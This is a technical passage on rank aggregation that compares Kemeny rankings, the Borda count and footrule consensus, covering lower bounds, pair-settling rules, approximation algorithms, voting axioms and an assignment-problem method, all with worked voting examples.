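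The simplest lower bound on the cost is the sum of the smaller pairwise count for every pair. Majority cycles can raise this bound, since every ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle. If several cycles have no arc in common, the smallest margin from each can be added to the bound. For the six items in Peters's construction, this gives 15 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 18. The ranking A>B>C>D>E>F has a cost of 18, which proves without any search that it is optimal.

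The bound is weaker when cycles overlap. In the earlier four-item example, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c and d by 8 each, and c and d each beat a by 4. Both cycles use the majority of a over b, so only one of them counts, and the bound on the total margin overruled is 4, below the true minimum of 6. Splitting the margin of a over b equally between the two cycles, 3 votes each, raises the bound to 6, as does the linear relaxation. Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam (2006), in *Improved Bounds for Computing Kemeny Rankings*, developed several bounds from cycles and linear programs and worked out which are stronger.

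The more the voters agree, the less searching remains. Davenport and Kalagnanam simulated voters who each agreed with a hidden ranking on any given pair of items with probability p. With 15 items, most problems needed no search when p was above 0.7. With 50 items and 25 voters, a quick greedy method usually matched the lower bound when p was above 0.7, so its ranking was provably optimal. With only five voters, p had to be about 0.9 for this to happen.

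### Settling pairs in advance

Many pairs of items have the same order in every Kemeny ranking, and a program can often identify them before it starts searching. The most useful shortcut is the extended Condorcet criterion, which ranks one group of items above the rest if each item in the group beats each item outside it by majority vote. The program can then order the two groups separately. Splitting 30 items into two groups of 15 reduces the number of subsets from about a billion to about 65,000 (2 × 2¹⁵).

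Betzler and colleagues also proved a rule based on three-quarters majorities. If at least three quarters of the voters agree on each comparison between an item x and another item, every Kemeny ranking follows those majorities, so x divides the other items into those above it and those below it. Once this rule has been applied, the number of items still to be ordered is less than 11 times the average Kendall tau distance between two input rankings, however many items there were at the start.

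They showed that the threshold cannot be lower than three quarters. A five-item version of their example has ten voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | x>y>a>b>c |
| 4 | a>b>c>x>y |
| 3 | y>a>b>c>x |

Every comparison involving x splits 7 to 3, and x beats y. But the only Kemeny ranking is y>a>b>c>x. It contradicts only the majority for x over y, which has a margin of 4. For each of a, b and c, a ranking with x above y would have to contradict either its majority over x, with a margin of 4, or y's majority over it, with a margin of 2. The contradicted margins would therefore total at least 6, because a, b and c would each add at least 2.

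The group rule always splits a profile at least as finely as the three-quarters rule, but it is slower, so Betzler and colleagues ran quicker rules first. They tested the combination on results from four search engines, keeping only pages that all four returned. This gave 36 profiles of 55 to 163 items, and they solved 22 of them in less than five minutes each. For the query "alcoholism", the rules alone determined the complete order of 115 pages. For "telecommuting", the rules settled the top 9 and bottom 13 of 131 pages, but not the 109 in between. A partial answer like this may be enough for a search engine. With dynamic programming for the small groups, the method found the top seven pages for every query.

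Phung and Hamel test pairs one at a time. Suppose x beats y but some ranking puts y above x, with a set Z of items between them. Moving y to just below x, or x to just above y, corrects their order and lowers the cost by the margin of x over y. But moving y down also overrules any majorities for y over items in Z, and moving x up overrules any majorities for items in Z over x. If at least one move must lower the total cost whatever Z contains, every Kemeny ranking puts x above y.

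In the four-item example, b beats c by 8 votes. If c were above b, moving c to just below b would gain 8 votes and lose at most 4, which is c's margin over a. So b is above c in every Kemeny ranking. The same move doesn't settle the order of a and b, even though a beats b by 6, because both c and d could lie between them.

A rule that Robin Milosz and Hamel published in 2020 gives the two moves equal weight. Phung and Hamel choose the best weights for each pair, which settles more pairs. Write m(x, y) for the margin of x over y, negative if y wins. Their condition is that, for some weight α between 0 and 1,

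m(x, y) > the sum, over each item z that could lie between them, of max(0, α · m(y, z) + (1 − α) · m(z, x)).

Each settled pair reduces the number of items that could lie between others, so the program repeats the test until it settles no more pairs. An extension settles further pairs that hold in at least one Kemeny ranking, which is enough if the user needs only one.

Phung and Hamel tested these rules on Mallows profiles with 500 items and 10 voters. The table gives averages over 100 profiles for each value of φ, where a higher φ means less accurate voters:

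| φ | Pairs settled | Largest group, extended Condorcet criterion alone | Largest group, with settled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 27 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 58 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 99.5% | 206 | 39 |
| 0.90 | 98.7% | 484 | 155 |
| 0.95 | 94.9% | 500 | 498 |

In the last row, about 95% of the pairs are settled, but the problem hardly splits because the remaining 5% link almost all the items into one group. The share of settled pairs can therefore be misleading, though settled pairs still help because the solver can treat them as fixed.

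Real rankings are often easier than this last case. Phung and Hamel tested more than 5,300 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Each profile had at least 20 items, and some had several hundred. Each also had at least one majority cycle or tie to resolve. On a MacBook Air, the solver finished all but four within its five-minute limit. For profiles of more than 320 items, it typically took about a second after the program had settled most of the pairs.

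### Local search

When an exact method takes too long, a program can start from a reasonable ranking and improve it by small changes. The simplest change is to swap two neighbours whenever a majority prefers the lower one, but this can stop before reaching the best ranking. In the four-item example, no swap of neighbours improves a>b>c>d, which overrules the majorities that prefer c and d to a, with a total margin of 8. Moving a to the bottom reduces that total to 6, but the first step, swapping a and b, makes the ranking worse.

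Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, reorder longer stretches instead. Any stretch of consecutive items in a Kemeny ranking must itself be a Kemeny ranking of those items, because otherwise reordering them would reduce the total disagreement with the input rankings. The procedure cuts a ranking into windows of equal length and finds the best order within each. It then shifts the windows by half their length and repeats the search, so that items can cross the old boundaries. For a fixed window length, the running time grows in proportion to the number of items.

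Windows of three items cannot improve a>b>c>d, because a>b>c and b>c>d are both optimal. A window of four finds the best ranking at once, but only because it includes every item. In general, a ranking that is optimal within every window can still be far from optimal overall if an item needs to move further than the window allows.

The same paper tests a method that splits large groups without guaranteeing that the split is correct. It sorts the items roughly by the number of majorities they win, cuts the list into blocks and solves each block exactly. With blocks of up to 16 items, one version found a Kemeny ranking for all 100 simulated profiles of 50 items and 20 voters. With five voters it did so for only 26 of 100, though its rankings' total disagreement with the voters exceeded the minimum by about 0.15% on average.

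### Methods with a guaranteed approximation factor

Some fast methods are proven to return a ranking whose Kemeny score is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible. The simplest method computes the Kemeny score of each input ranking and returns the one with the lowest score. Its approximation factor is 2, and the proof uses only the triangle inequality.

Let C be the lowest possible cost, and let dᵢ be the distance from input ranking i to some Kemeny ranking. These N distances add up to C, so the smallest is at most C/N. Take the input ranking with that smallest distance. Its distance to any other input ranking j is at most dᵢ + dⱼ, so its total cost is at most

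(N − 1)dᵢ + (C − dᵢ) = C + (N − 2)dᵢ ≤ 2(1 − 1/N)C.

The best input ranking does at least as well. The factor is 1 for two rankings, as expected, since both are Kemeny rankings, and 4/3 for three. In Peters's six-item profile, each of the three input rankings has a Kemeny score of 20, while the minimum is 18.

KwikSort, by Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman, sorts items by pairwise majority. It picks a random item as the pivot, puts every item that a majority of the rankings place above the pivot in one group and the rest in a lower group, then sorts each group the same way. If the majorities contain no cycles or ties, it always returns the Kemeny ranking.

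When the majority preferences contain a cycle, the result depends on the pivot. The four-item example, which thirty ballots can produce, has a lowest Kemeny score of 81. If a is the first pivot, c and d go above it and b goes below, which gives a score of 91. Starting with b gives 83, and starting with c or d gives 81. The average over the four starting pivots is 84, about 4% above the minimum.

KwikSort's expected Kemeny score is at most twice the minimum, the same factor as for the best input ranking. But the two methods do badly on different profiles. When only a few voters dissent on each pair, a randomly chosen input ranking can score almost twice the minimum, because its own departures from the majority add to the disagreement those voters already cause. KwikSort does well on these profiles because the majorities are large and cycles are rare. Running both methods and keeping the better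 result reduces the factor to 11/7, or about 1.57.

Ailon, Charikar and Newman reduced the factor further, to 4/3, by solving the linear relaxation first. If the relaxation gives c(x, p) = 0.7 for an item x and the pivot p, the program puts x above p with probability 0.7 instead of following the majority. It then compares the result with the best input ranking, as before. These guarantees hold on average over the random choices. Bredereck also cites a method by Anke van Zuylen and David Williamson that uses no randomness and has a factor of 8/5. Footrule matching has a factor of 2, and the Borda count has a factor of 5.

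In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy presented an approximation scheme that can guarantee a Kemeny score within 1%, or any other chosen percentage, of the minimum, in a time that grows as a power of the number of items. But Bredereck notes that the scheme is far too slow for practical use. There is still no fast method with an approximation factor well below 4/3.

The 2026 paper by Phung and Hamel proves an approximation factor of 4 for a method that ranks items by the number of majorities they win, and 5 for a relative of the Borda count. These guarantees cover a harder problem, in which the user requires certain items to rank above others. For example, a biologist might already know the order of some steps in a metabolic process and want a consensus of noisy laboratory rankings that respects it.

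For a particular profile, a lower bound is often more informative than any of these factors. If a ranking has a Kemeny score of 1,010 and the linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 1,000, that score is at most 1% above the minimum, whichever method produced the ranking.

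## What the Borda count minimises

The Borda count can be computed without searching through possible rankings. On each ballot of n items, the item in position k gets n − k points, so the top item gets n − 1 and the bottom item gets none. Sorting the items by total points, highest first, gives the same order as sorting them by average position, lowest first, because an item's points and positions add up to N × n over N ballots. A program reads each of the N × n positions once and then sorts n totals, and Dwork and colleagues describe the running time as linear. A hundred rankings of a thousand items take about 100,000 additions and one sort.

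De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, translated the memoir in which Borda justified the equal steps between places. Borda argued that if a voter writes A, B, C, nothing suggests that the voter considers B closer to A than to C, so both steps should count the same. In his example of 21 electors, one voted A>B>C, seven A>C>B, seven B>C>A and six C>B>A. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, C gets 47, B gets 42 and A gets 37, the reverse of their order by first-place votes.

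Amodio and colleagues point out that Maurice Kendall, the statistician after whom the Kendall tau distance is named, proposed ranking items by their mean position. This is Borda's method, whereas the Kemeny ranking minimises the total Kendall tau distance.

### The pairwise table, added up by rows

An item in position k on a ballot is above n − k others, which is also its number of points. Adding up over all ballots gives

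Borda score of x = the sum of v(x, y) over all other items y.

For the eleven voters:

| Item | Votes over a | Votes over b | Votes over c | Borda score | Sum of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 6 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| b | 5 | – | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| c | 5 | 3 | – | 8 | 25 |

The same pairwise counts give the Borda ranking b>a>c and the Kemeny ranking a>b>c. The Borda count adds all eight votes for b over c to b's total, which helps b against a. Under the Kemeny rule, once b is above c, the size of b's majority over c does not affect the order of a and b.

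Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, use a version of the Borda score that adds up an item's margins over the others, counting defeats as negative. It gives the same ranking as the usual score, and the scores always add up to zero. Here a has 1 + 1 = 2, b has −1 + 5 = 4 and c has −1 − 5 = −6. Although a beats both other items, b ranks first because its five-vote victory over c outweighs its one-vote defeat by a.

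The Borda winner is also the item that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring items to reach the top of every ballot, a result that *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026) attributes to Farkas and Nitzan (1979). These swaps are the unit of the Kendall tau distance, and each one moves the item past another that a voter preferred to it. For the eleven voters, b needs 9 swaps, a needs 10 and c needs 14. This count covers only the disagreements that involve the winner, while Kemeny's method counts disagreements over every pair in the ranking.

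### Why average positions minimise squared displacement

Let τ(i) be the position of item i in a candidate ranking, σ(i) its position on one ballot, and R(i) the sum of its positions on all the ballots. Expanding the square gives

(τ(i) − σ(i))² = τ(i)² + σ(i)² − 2τ(i)σ(i).

Now add this up over all items and all ballots. Every ranking uses each of the positions 1 to n once, so the first two terms each add up to N(1² + 2² + … + n²), whichever candidate ranking is tested. Only the last term varies:

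total squared displacement = 2N(1² + 2² + … + n²) − 2 × the sum of τ(i)R(i) over all items.

The best ranking therefore maximises the sum of τ(i)R(i). By the rearrangement inequality, this sum is largest when τ(i) and R(i) are in the same order, so the item with the smallest R(i) should get position 1, the next smallest position 2, and so on.

To see why, suppose a ranking puts x in position p and y in a later position q, but x has the larger sum of positions, so R(x) > R(y). Swapping them increases the sum of products by (q − p)(R(x) − R(y)), which is positive, so the total squared displacement falls by twice that amount. Any ranking that is not sorted by average position can be improved in this way. If two items have the same average, swapping them leaves the total unchanged, so both orders are equally good.

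For the eleven voters, the constant is 2 × 11 × (1 + 4 + 9) = 308:

| Ranking | Sum of τ(i)R(i) | Total squared displacement | Kemeny cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| b>a>c | 137 | 34 | 14 |
| a>b>c | 136 | 36 | 13 |
| b>c>a | 133 | 42 | 15 |
| a>c>b | 131 | 46 | 18 |
| c>b>a | 128 | 52 | 20 |
| c>a>b | 127 | 54 | 19 |

*Deepest voting on rankings* (2026) states the general result that the Borda count minimises total squared displacement, just as the Kemeny rule minimises total Kendall tau distance. If positions did not have to be whole numbers, the average positions would minimise total squared displacement, which *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) derives by setting the gradient to zero. These averages are 1.82 for b, 1.91 for a and 2.27 for c. Replacing them with 1, 2 and 3 hides how close a and b are, so the averages are worth publishing alongside the ranking.

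### How a Condorcet winner loses

Item a wins both of its pairwise comparisons but comes second in the Borda ranking. Five ballots put a last, two positions away from first, so ranking it first would add 5 × 2² = 20 to the sum of squared differences in position. Ranking it second adds 11, because it is then one position away from its place on each of the eleven ballots. Moving a from first to second therefore lowers the sum by 9, while moving b up to first raises b's share from 8 to 15, so the swap lowers the total by 2.

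Item a even has a majority of first places, six out of eleven. Borda worked out how many first places an item needs to be certain of winning under his method. In the worst case, every voter who does not rank the item first ranks it last and puts the same rival first, while the item's supporters all rank that rival second. The item then wins only if it has more than (n − 1)/n of the first places. With three items it needs more than two thirds, which is at least eight of the eleven votes here, and with four it needs more than three quarters. If there are at least as many items as voters, it needs every first place. Borda remarked that this might justify the practice of "one nation to the North" in electing its kings.

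Giving more points for first place does not guarantee that a majority's first choice wins. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) shows that with three items and enough voters, that choice can lose under any fixed points that reward second place above third. For example, suppose the places are worth 10, 1 and 0 points, eleven voters rank a>b>c and ten rank b>c>a. Then b beats a by 111 points to 110.

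Sometimes no points system at all elects the Condorcet winner. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, gives an example with 18 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a>b>c |
| 5 | a>c>b |
| 6 | b>a>c |
| 1 | b>c>a |
| 3 | c>b>a |

Item b beats both a and c by 10 votes to 8. But a has eight first places to b's seven, and each has six second places, so a scores higher than b however many points a second place earns.

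The Borda count limits how far a Condorcet winner can fall. A Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so its margin score is above the average of zero. It therefore cannot come last, and it always finishes above an item that loses every comparison, whose score must be negative. Saari (2022) states in *Selecting a voting method* that no other points system guarantees that a Condorcet winner finishes above such an item.

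### Adding and removing items

Item c is last in the Borda ranking of the eleven voters, but removing it changes the winner from b to a, which beats b by 6 votes to 5. Each remaining item's margin score loses that item's margin over c, so a goes from 2 to 2 − 1 = 1, and b goes from 4 to 4 − 5 = −1.

Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that under every reasonable rule, removing an item can sometimes reverse the order of others. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) compares how far different rules avoid these reversals. Removing the top or bottom item from a Kemeny ranking never changes the order of the rest, but removing either from a Borda ranking can.

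Two elimination rules use this effect. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the item with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the other scores, and Nanson's removes every item at or below the average score. A Condorcet winner is always above the average, so it survives every round. For the eleven voters, Baldwin's rule removes c, then b, and gives a>b>c, the Kemeny ranking. Goto and Nakada mention that Marquette, Michigan, used this kind of count in municipal elections but repealed the ordinance in 1933 because it was complex and costly.

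An item need not leave the ballot to have this effect. The economist Eric Maskin gives an example in which it only moves. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, starts with 45% of voters ranking x>z>y and 55% ranking y>x>z. The first group then moves z to the bottom:

| Ranking of the 45% | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z | Borda ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
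| x>z>y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x>y>z |
| x>y>z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y>x>z |

The points are from 100 voters, who each give 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. No voter has changed which of x and y they rank higher, but y has overtaken x.

Maskin defends this result. A voter who puts z between x and y has probably given some evidence of a strong preference between them. For that voter, x and y are the best and worst of the three items, and if nothing known in advance distinguishes the items, the expected gap between best and worst is larger than the gap between neighbours. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker independence condition, under which the consensus order of x and y may depend on how many items each voter places between them, but on nothing else about the other items. He proves that only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several others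 that almost all familiar rules meet.

In the eleven-voter profile, all five voters who prefer b to a rank c between them, but only three of the six who prefer a to b do so. With one point per position, the first group gives b 10 more points than a, and the second gives a 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9 more points than b, so b finishes one point ahead.

The argument is weaker when someone chooses the extra item on purpose. Suppose 60 voters prefer candidate r to b and 40 prefer b to r. The party behind b nominates a second candidate, b′, whom every voter ranks directly below b. Now 60 voters rank r>b>b′ and 40 rank b>b′>r, so b wins with 140 points to r's 120. The 40 voters rank b′ between b and r because b′ is like b, not because they like b more than before, so the assumption that nothing distinguishes the items is false.

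Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) argues that the other party's only effective reply is to nominate a second candidate too, and that the parties can keep adding candidates indefinitely. A second candidate r′, ranked directly below r, puts r back in front by 220 points to 180. A third candidate from b's party then brings b level with r at 280. Similar candidates help their party under Borda, whereas they split its vote under plurality voting. The problem is most serious where the competitors can choose who stands, and matters less when the list of items is fixed in advance, as with the drivers in a season.

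### Young's axioms

In 1974, Young proved that the Borda count is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies four particular axioms. Nitzan and Rubinstein published a version for whole rankings in 1981, and Goto and Nakada present it alongside Young's axioms.

Neutrality again means that the rule treats all items alike. Faithfulness means that a lone voter's first choice wins. Cancellation means that if every pair of items is tied, all the items tie. Consistency means that if two separate groups have any winners in common, those are exactly the winners when the groups combine. In the version for rankings, consistency means that for any pair x and y, if both groups place x above y, so does the combined group.

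This requirement differs from the consistency that the Kemeny rule satisfies, which applies only when two groups agree on a whole ranking. In the earlier example, both committees put a first under the Kemeny rule, but c came first when they combined. Under the Borda count, a leads in the first committee with 11 points to b's 10 and c's 9, and in the second with 8 to c's 7 and b's 0. The combined vote adds the two committees' totals, so a wins with 19 points to c's 16.

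For three items, it is fairly easy to see why only the Borda count is left. Cancellation and consistency together imply that only margins matter, by the argument that Young and Levenglick later used. Now take the three ballots a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, so all three items must tie by neutrality. Consistency then implies that adding such a cycle to any profile leaves the winners unchanged. If two profiles have the same number of voters and the same Borda scores, their margins differ only by such a cycle, so the winners can depend only on the Borda scores. Faithfulness ensures that higher scores are better.

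### Do cycles cancel?

The mathematician Donald Saari bases his defence of the Borda count on this cancellation. He divides a three-item profile into four parts. One contains equal numbers of each ranking and doesn't affect any result. In another, every points system and every pairwise comparison agree. The remaining two cause all the conflicts between methods. One consists of pairs of opposite ballots, such as a>b>c and c>b>a, which affect every points system except Borda's but leave the margins unchanged. The other consists of cycles, which affect the margins but give every item the same number of points. Saari argues that both should count as ties, and the Borda count is the only points system that treats them that way.

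Among the eleven voters, three of the b>c>a ballots are exact opposites of the three a>c>b ballots. Removing these six leaves three voters with a>b>c and two with b>c>a, and changes neither the Borda ranking nor the Kemeny ranking. Opposite ballots cancel under both methods, so this property is a reason to prefer the Borda count to other points systems, but not to the Kemeny rule.

The whole difference comes from the cyclic part. Going round the cycle, the margins are 1 for a over b, 5 for b over c and −1 for c over a, an average of 5/3. Subtracting that average from each gives:

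| Comparison | Margin | Cyclic part | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |
| b over c | 5 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| c over a | −1 | 5/3 | −8/3 |

Without the cyclic part, b beats a by 2/3, a beats c by 8/3, and b beats c by the sum of the two. Saari proves that the margins always add up this way with three items, and that the resulting order is the Borda ranking. In his view, a's majority over b comes from the cyclic part, and pairwise voting is at fault.

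But these eleven voters have no majority cycle, and nobody voted c>a>b, so there is no complete cycle of ballots to remove. The 5/3 is a component of the margins and doesn't correspond to a group of voters. To apply Saari's principle to actual ballots, suppose six more people vote, two each for c>b>a, b>a>c and a>c>b. Every item gains six points, so the Borda ranking is still b>a>c. But b now beats a by 9 votes to 8, so the Kemeny ranking changes from a>b>c to b>a>c. Saari would ask why six ballots that put each item first, second and last equally often should change the winner.

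A defender of Condorcet can answer that the six ballots are balanced among the three items but not between a and b. Four of the six voters prefer b to a, and without c everyone would count those ballots as four votes to two. The disagreement is therefore about whether a tie among three items implies a tie between any two of them, as Saari's symmetry argument requires.

Saari also argues that pairwise voting discards the fact that each voter's preferences are consistent. The three ballots of a cycle produce the same pairwise counts as two imaginary voters who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, plus a third voter with all three preferences reversed. This is true, but it does not favour the Borda count, whose scores come from the same pairwise counts and are therefore also the same for both groups.

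His case is more persuasive when the majorities really do form a cycle, since there is then no Condorcet winner to protect. In one of his examples, thirty voters rank six candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | a>b>c>d>e>f |
| 10 | b>c>d>e>f>a |
| 10 | c>d>e>f>a>b |

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 20 votes to 10. The Kemeny ranking is the second group's ballot, which puts b first. The Borda count puts c first with 120 points, ahead of b and d with 90 each. Electing either b or c overrules a two-thirds majority, but ten voters rank b last and nobody ranks c below third.

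## Footrule consensus as a matching of items to positions

A footrule ranking minimises the total absolute difference between its items' positions and their positions in the input rankings. Like the Borda count, the method needs only the positions, but scoring each item separately is not enough to find the ranking. For the eleven voters it gives b>c>a, which differs from both earlier results and puts the Condorcet winner last.

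*How Similar Are Two Elections?* (2026) calls the method Litvak's rule. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues showed how to compute it in polynomial time by treating it as an assignment problem, such as giving n workers n different jobs at the lowest total cost.

### One cost for each item and position

Write τ for the candidate ranking and σ for an input ranking. Adding up the differences in position item by item instead of ballot by ballot gives

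total footrule distance = the sum over all items i of W(i, τ(i)),

where W(i, p) is the sum of |σ(i) − p| over all the input rankings. W(i, p) is the cost of putting item i in position p, and it does not depend on where the other items go. For example, six of the eleven voters put a first and five put it last, so second place costs 6 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 11. The full table is:

| Item | Cost of 1st | Cost of 2nd | Cost of 3rd |
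|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| b | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| c | 14 | 3 | 8 |

The Kemeny cost cannot be split up this way. In a>b>c, the pairs that include b contradict 5 + 3 = 8 votes. In c>b>a, b is still second, but those pairs contradict 8 + 6 = 14 votes. So a table cannot list a single Kemeny cost for putting b second.

*How Similar Are Two Elections?* draws the same contrast in a different problem. The same voters rank two sets of candidates, and the task is to pair candidates across the sets so that each voter's two ballots are as similar as possible. This is again an assignment problem under the footrule distance, but it is NP-hard under the Kendall tau distance.

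Squared displacement does split into a cost for each item and position. But the only fact about an item that affects the difference between its costs in two positions is the sum of its positions on the ballots, which is why the Borda count can simply sort by that sum. With absolute differences, the change from one position to the next is

W(i, p + 1) − W(i, p) = the rankings with i in the top p positions − the rankings with i lower down.

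Five voters put b first and six put it lower, so b's total distance from the positions voters gave it is 1 less in second place than in first. Eight put b in the top two and three put it last, so the total is 5 more in third place than in second. These differences depend on how the item's positions are spread out, which a single average cannot show.

The same formula lets a program fill in the table in about nN + n² steps, using a running count to get each cell from the one before it. *Efficient Rank Aggregation via Lehmer Codes* (2017) gives n²N steps for this stage, the time needed to calculate every cell from scratch, and another n³ for the matching.

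### Finding the cheapest matching

The items and positions can be represented as a graph, with items as points on the left, positions as points on the right, and an edge of weight W(i, p) joining each item i to each position p. The graph is bipartite, meaning that edges only run between the two sides. A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every point exactly once, so it gives each item one position and each position one item. Every perfect matching is therefore a ranking, and any with the smallest total weight is a footrule ranking.

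The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying all n! possibilities. It relies on every matching using exactly one cell from each row and one from each column of the cost table. Subtracting a number from a whole row or column therefore lowers the total of every matching by that number, so the matchings stay in the same order from lowest total to highest.

| Item | Original costs | After subtracting the minimums | After the adjustment |
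|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10, 11, 12 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| b | 9, 8, 13 | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 2 |
| c | 14, 3, 8 | 11, 0, 3 | 10, 0, 2 |

The smallest entries in the three rows are 10, 8 and 3. Subtracting them from their rows leaves 2 as the smallest entry in the third column, and subtracting that from the column brings the total removed to 23. A matching of all zeros would now be optimal, but b and c both have their only zero in second place. The algorithm therefore subtracts 1 from every entry in the rows of b and c and adds 1 to every entry in the column for second place. This creates a zero for b in first place and raises the total removed to 24.

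The table now has zeros for b in first place, c in second and a in third. Every matching's total is exactly 24 lower than in the original table, and no remaining entry is negative, so no ranking can have an original total below 24. The ranking b>c>a has a total of exactly 24, so it is optimal.

The algorithm adds one item to the matching at a time, sometimes moving earlier items to make room. With careful bookkeeping, each addition takes about n² steps for n items, so the whole calculation takes O(n³) time, or about a billion basic steps for 1,000 items. Dwork and colleagues give a lower figure of n^2.5. The number of input rankings affects only the time it takes to fill in the table.

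A general linear programming solver also works. The linear program has a variable x(i, p) of at least 0 for each cell, requires every row and every column to add up to 1, and minimises the sum of W(i, p) · x(i, p). A solution could split an item between two positions, but there is always an equally good solution in whole numbers. The linear relaxation for the Kemeny rule does not guarantee this.

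To see why, suppose a solution contains a fraction. Its row adds up to 1, so it must contain another fraction, whose column must contain another, and so on. These cells eventually form a loop that alternates between rows and columns. Raising every second cell in the loop by a small amount and lowering the others by the same amount keeps all row and column totals at 1. The objective changes at a constant rate during this shift, so either the shift or its opposite does not increase it. Continuing in that direction until some cell reaches 0 or 1 leaves fewer fractions, and repeating the procedure removes them all without increasing the objective.

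### Why the Condorcet winner comes last

The six possible rankings of the eleven-voter profile have these totals:

| Ranking | Cost of 1st + 2nd + 3rd | Total footrule distance |
|---|---|---|
| b>c>a | 9 + 3 + 12 | 24 |
| a>b>c | 10 + 8 + 8 | 26 |
| a>c>b | 10 + 3 + 13 | 26 |
| b>a>c | 9 + 11 + 8 | 28 |
| c>b>a | 14 + 8 + 12 | 34 |
| c>a>b | 14 + 11 + 13 | 38 |

The voters disagree so sharply about a that no position suits it well, and its footrule distance rises only from 10 in first place to 12 in last. Item c fits second place far better than any other, which leaves first and last place for a and b. Putting b first instead of last reduces the total distance by 4, while putting a last instead of first adds only 2. The consensus therefore ranks a last, even though more voters put it first than last.

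The footrule distance also equals twice a sum of counts, one for each boundary between neighbouring positions p and p + 1. Each count is the number of items in the top p of the first ranking that are not in the top p of the second. Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei (2025) use a recursive version of this count in *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation*.

Three items have two boundaries, so each ballot adds 2 to the total if its top item differs from that of the consensus, and another 2 if its bottom item differs. The footrule ranking therefore maximises the number of first places its top item receives plus the number of last places its bottom item receives. Item a has the most first places, 6, and the most last places, 5, but it cannot be both top and bottom. With a on top and b or c at the bottom, the sum is 6 + 3 = 9. With b on top and a at the bottom, it is 5 + 5 = 10.

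This is a poor result for the majority. Five voters get the ranking they submitted, but the other six are at a footrule distance of 4 from it, the largest possible with three items. Under a>b>c, only five voters would be at distance 4, while three would be at distance 2 and three would get their own ranking. The six voters who prefer a lose because they split evenly over the order of b and c, while the five who put a last all submitted the same ballot. If all six had voted a>b>c, that ranking would have won with a total distance of 20, against 24 for the ranking the other five submitted.

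Borda's example with 21 electors shows the same effect between two leading candidates. Thirteen electors rank A last, so the footrule also puts A last. Seven rank B first and six rank C first, so the footrule ranking is B>C>A. But C beats B by 13 votes to 8, and both the Kemeny rule and the Borda count put C first.

If every voter ranks x above y, at least one footrule ranking does too, because swapping the two in a ranking that has y above x never increases any voter's footrule distance. A bare majority does not guarantee such a ranking, because the swap can increase the distance for the voters who disagree. The footrule also lacks the Borda count's guarantee that a Condorcet winner never comes last.

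Ties are also common in small profiles. In Condorcet's paradox, all six rankings have a footrule total of 8, but only three are Kemeny rankings. In Saari's example with thirty voters, four footrule rankings tie at 200. Two start with b, like the Kemeny ranking, and two with c, like the Borda ranking. A matching program normally returns only one of the tied rankings, and which one may depend on the order in which the items are listed. Anyone publishing the result should check for other tied rankings.

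### When median positions give the answer

An item's median position is the middle one when its positions on all the ballots are listed in order. Dwork and colleagues state that if the items' median positions form a ranking, with each position used once, that ranking is a footrule ranking.

The proof starts from the effect of moving item i from position p to p + 1, which adds 1 to W(i, p) for each voter who ranks the item in the top p and subtracts 1 for each voter who ranks it lower. W(i, p) therefore falls as long as most voters rank the item lower than p, and stops falling at the item's median position, where it is smallest. Adding these minimum values over all the items gives a lower bound on the total for any ranking. If the medians form a ranking, that ranking reaches the bound and so minimises the total. With an even number of voters, an item may have several medians, and any choice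 of medians that forms a ranking minimises the total.

The eleven voters' rankings do not meet this condition, because the median positions are 1 for a and 2 for both b and c. The lower bound is 10 + 8 + 3 = 21, but the best ranking has a total footrule distance of 24.

Sorting the items by median puts a first, followed by the tied items b and c in either order. The total is 26, about 8% above the minimum. Sorting misses the minimum because it places each item separately. It puts a first because a adds least to the total there, without considering that b would add much less in first place than in third.

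This shortcut probably explains a discrepancy over running time. Phung and Hamel (2026) state that computing a ranking with the lowest footrule distance takes O(n log n) time, which is the time needed to sort n medians once they are known. Exact matching starts from a table of n² costs, and the standard algorithm takes about n³ steps. Phung and Hamel also give an approximation factor of 2 for the Kemeny cost, but the proof of that factor requires an exact footrule ranking and does not cover sorted medians.

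Sorted medians have a weaker guarantee: their total footrule distance is at most three times the minimum. Sorting produces the ranking closest to the list of medians, so that list is at least as close to the sorted ranking as to the best footrule ranking. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any ballot to the sorted ranking is therefore at most the sum of three distances: from the ballot to the medians, from the medians back to the ballot, and from the ballot to the best ranking. Summed over all voters, the first two distances each total at most the minimum, because each median minimises the total distance to its item's positions on the ballots. The third totals exactly the minimum.

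### Updating the result as ballots arrive

The operator of a website that collects rankings continuously may not want to solve a new matching after every ballot. Alimi and colleagues replace the matching with a procedure that updates the consensus in O(n log n) time, using a table of n² counts whose size does not grow with the number of ballots. The procedure divides the positions into an upper and a lower half and fills the upper half with the items that appear there most often. It then divides each half in the same way until every item has its own position.

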